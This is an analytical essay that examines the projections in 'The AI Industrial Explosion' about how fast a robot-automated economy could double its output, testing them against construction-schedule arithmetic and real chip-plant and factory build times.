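| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
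| Also construction and equipment delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also some consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference, so the one-year figure describes an economy that devotes itself almost entirely to growth.

The result also depends heavily on robots being able to build and install things. Construction rises from 4.7% of output in today's economy to 19.5% in the fastest-growing one, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The calculation assumes that advanced AI would solve robots' lack of dexterity.

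The estimated doubling time is less sensitive to how much work robots do for their price. The main estimate assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in about 18 months instead of 11. A robot that did a tenth as much work for the same price would have a similar effect on costs.

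Long construction times would also slow growth less than one might expect. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, while most factories now take one to two years. It also allows only weeks or months for transporting, installing and commissioning equipment, which would be too short for some chipmaking machines. But even if buildings took an average of two years to become useful and equipment took six months, output would double in about 18 months.

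A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own delays. It assumes that permits take no time and that construction matches the fastest times on record. It keeps some physical limits, such as the time concrete needs to harden and the time a chip plant needs to raise its yield (the share of its chips that work).

It also leaves out order backlogs. A large electrical transformer takes about three months to build, but customers wait years for one. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but less so for the years when robots would still be building those factories and would need the most transformers.

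Binder does treat those years separately, and expects the whole economy to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. The part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on this transition includes a simple model in which the existing economy puts a share s of its output into automated industry every year. Total output has doubled when automated industry produces as much as the old economy, which takes:

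ln(1 + g × c ÷ s) ÷ g

Here c is the value of the buildings and equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If g is 0.6 and c is $1.50, the first doubling takes almost four years when the economy invests 10% of its output, and almost three years when it invests 20%.

A shortage of chips might slow the process further, because every robot needs computing power. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck, but still expects fairly fast growth.

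### What if people still had to do one task in 20?

Robots will probably be able to do most trades work before they can do all of it. Binder argues that the tasks they can't yet do would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. Binder expects that someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

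The arithmetic is correct if a task means a share of working hours. If a product used to take 20 hours of human work and now takes one, the same workforce can make 20 times as many. But robots would have to do 95% of the work to achieve that. If they did half, output could only double.

Binder's argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the jobs that remain. Suppose 5 of every 100 workers are pipefitters, and fitting pipe is the only job that robots can't do. If a share r of the other 95 workers can become pipefitters, the number of pipefitters grows by a factor of:

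(5 + 95r) ÷ 5 = 1 + 19r

If every worker can retrain, there are 20 times as many pipefitters and output can grow 20-fold. If one in ten can, output can grow about threefold. In the first few years the share who can retrain might be close to zero because apprenticeships are long, though AI guidance could raise it sooner.

### Why the order of work matters

Counting hours also ignores the order in which crews have to work. Nobody can test a gas line before a pipefitter has joined it, or start a machine before the gas line has passed its test. If robots finish everything else but no pipefitter is available for two months, the factory opens two months late, even if the pipefitter's job takes only a day.

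For a single factory, the calendar is therefore a better guide than the number of hours worked. If a project takes T months, and robots speed up a share a of that time by a factor of s, the new time is:

T[(1 − a) + a/s]

Suppose a factory takes 36 months, and robots do the work that fills 60% of that time four times as fast. These numbers are only for illustration:

36 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4) = 19.8 months

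Even infinitely fast robots could not get the total below 14.4 months (36 × 0.4), because they would not speed up the other 40%.

Working around the clock could provide a fourfold speedup by itself. A site that runs 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, so robots replacing the workers one for one and working nonstop at human speed would do the work 4.2 times as fast (168 ÷ 40). At half of human speed, they would be 2.1 times as fast, and the project would take about 25 months. At one fifth of human speed, they would be slower than the people they replaced, and the project would take 40 months. The contractor could bring in more robots, but only as many as could fit on the site and work at the same time.

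Vernon thinks robot crews could greatly shorten construction schedules, because houses under construction stand empty much of the time until the next trade arrives. A robot could switch from carpentry to plumbing immediately. In the early 1980s, competing crews put up a standard house in under three hours, but professionals had spent months planning the work, and many workers stood around waiting to do a few minutes of work.

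Vernon estimates that an ordinary house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work, and that 100 robots could build most houses in a day. Working around the clock at human speed, 100 robots could do 2,400 hours of work in a day, so a 5,000-hour house would take about two days. Vernon warns that crews working in parallel can't adjust each piece to fit the one before it. That would be a serious problem for pipework in a crowded ceiling.

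A long schedule delays one factory much more than it slows the growth of a whole economy, because builders can work on many factories at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a simplified economy in which new buildings and equipment become useful only after a delay of L years. If the economy would grow at a rate k without the delay, its actual growth rate satisfies:

g = k × e^(−gL)

The average delay is about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout the project. With k at 0.8, as in the one-industry example, 36 months of construction gives a doubling time of about 20 months. Cutting construction to 19.8 months reduces the doubling time only to about 16 months. This supports Binder's view that delays alone wouldn't prevent rapid growth if robots can do all the work. The shorter schedule would matter much more to a company that needs a particular chip plant.

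### How long do factories take now?

Construction times vary widely even when people do all the work. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's estimates.

| Location | Permits and design | Construction | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 to 20 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10 to 18 months | 24 months | 34 months |
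| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 to 15 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6 to 13 months | 13 months | 19 months |

US projects take 19 months longer than Taiwanese ones. Permits and design account for 8 of those months and construction for the other 11. Builders in Taiwan are faster partly because they work around the clock and have more experience. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz told an industry meeting that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the crews do the same work every day.

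Records of finished plants also show that the United States is slower. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, compared 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas. US projects slowed from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642. The difference in the 2010s was about nine months, fairly close to Exyte's eleven. But Taiwan's 642 days are 21 months, much longer than Exyte's 13, perhaps because the two sets of figures have different end points.

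TSMC's site in Arizona gives some idea of how long the last stage takes. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that machines would start moving into the second fab there in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That leaves about 7 to 14 months to install and test the machines and increase output. The timing is similar for TSMC's planned plant in Texas, where most of the $14 billion equipment budget falls in 2030, a year before production is due to start, according to Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026).

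Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went up much faster. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, and the factory was ready for production ten months later, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019). Tesla was making trial cars while it finished getting its manufacturing licence. It delivered the first cars on 30 December, according to the Shanghai government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024). *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a construction time of 168 days for this factory, about half of the ten months.

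Tesla later built a battery plant in the same part of Shanghai. According to the Lin-gang government, the plant made its first product nine months after Tesla acquired the land. Car and battery plants are easier to build than chip plants, but these projects suggest that planning, quick permits and long working hours can save a lot of time without robots that can do skilled trades work.

### How much of the time is labour?

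No public schedule for a chip plant separates time spent waiting for workers from other waiting time, but figures from Exyte and TSMC allow a rough split for a US plant.

| Stage | Approximate time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 14 to 20 months | Regulators, engineers |
| Building until the machines arrive | 10 to 17 months | Mostly labour, with some curing and deliveries |
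| Installing and testing machines | 7 to 14 months | Labour, deliveries, repeated tests |

The middle row is Exyte's 24 months of construction minus TSMC's 7 to 14 months. It could be too low, because TSMC's target is volume production, which may come after Exyte stops counting.

**Permits.** Construction robots can't shorten this stage. AI might help engineers finish designs and applications sooner, but officials would still have to review them. Vernon suggests officials could speed up inspections during construction by watching video from the robots.

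Blaschitz says a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, which is equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for 24 months. That range falls between Micron's planned peak workforce at Clay and the workforce at TSMC's Arizona site. With so many people needed, labour probably limits the speed of much of the building stage.

Concrete curing usually adds weeks rather than months to construction. Engineers commonly specify the strength concrete must reach after 28 days, but crews can often build on it sooner. Precast pieces cure for about two weeks where they are made, while other work goes on. Curing would matter more if robots finished the surrounding work in days.

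Standard factory machines arrive within weeks of an order, but specialised ones can take more than a year. The wait often doesn't delay a factory today, because the owner can order the machines while the building is going up. If robots halved construction time, more buildings would be finished before their machines arrived, unless suppliers sped up too.

**Testing.** Some tests take the same time however fast a technician or robot works. A wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced fab. Engineers can check individual steps along the way, but they have to wait until the end to see how the first chips turned out, and they may then have to adjust the process and try again.

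The illustrative 60% in the schedule formula is therefore generous. Construction makes up 63% of Exyte's 38 months, so 60% would mean that labour limited the pace on nearly every day of construction. In that case, a fourfold speedup would cut the total to about 20 months. If labour limited the pace for only 15 months, the same speedup would cut the total to about 27 months. A US project could also take about 27 months without robots if it kept its current permit time and its crews built as fast as Exyte says Taiwan's do.
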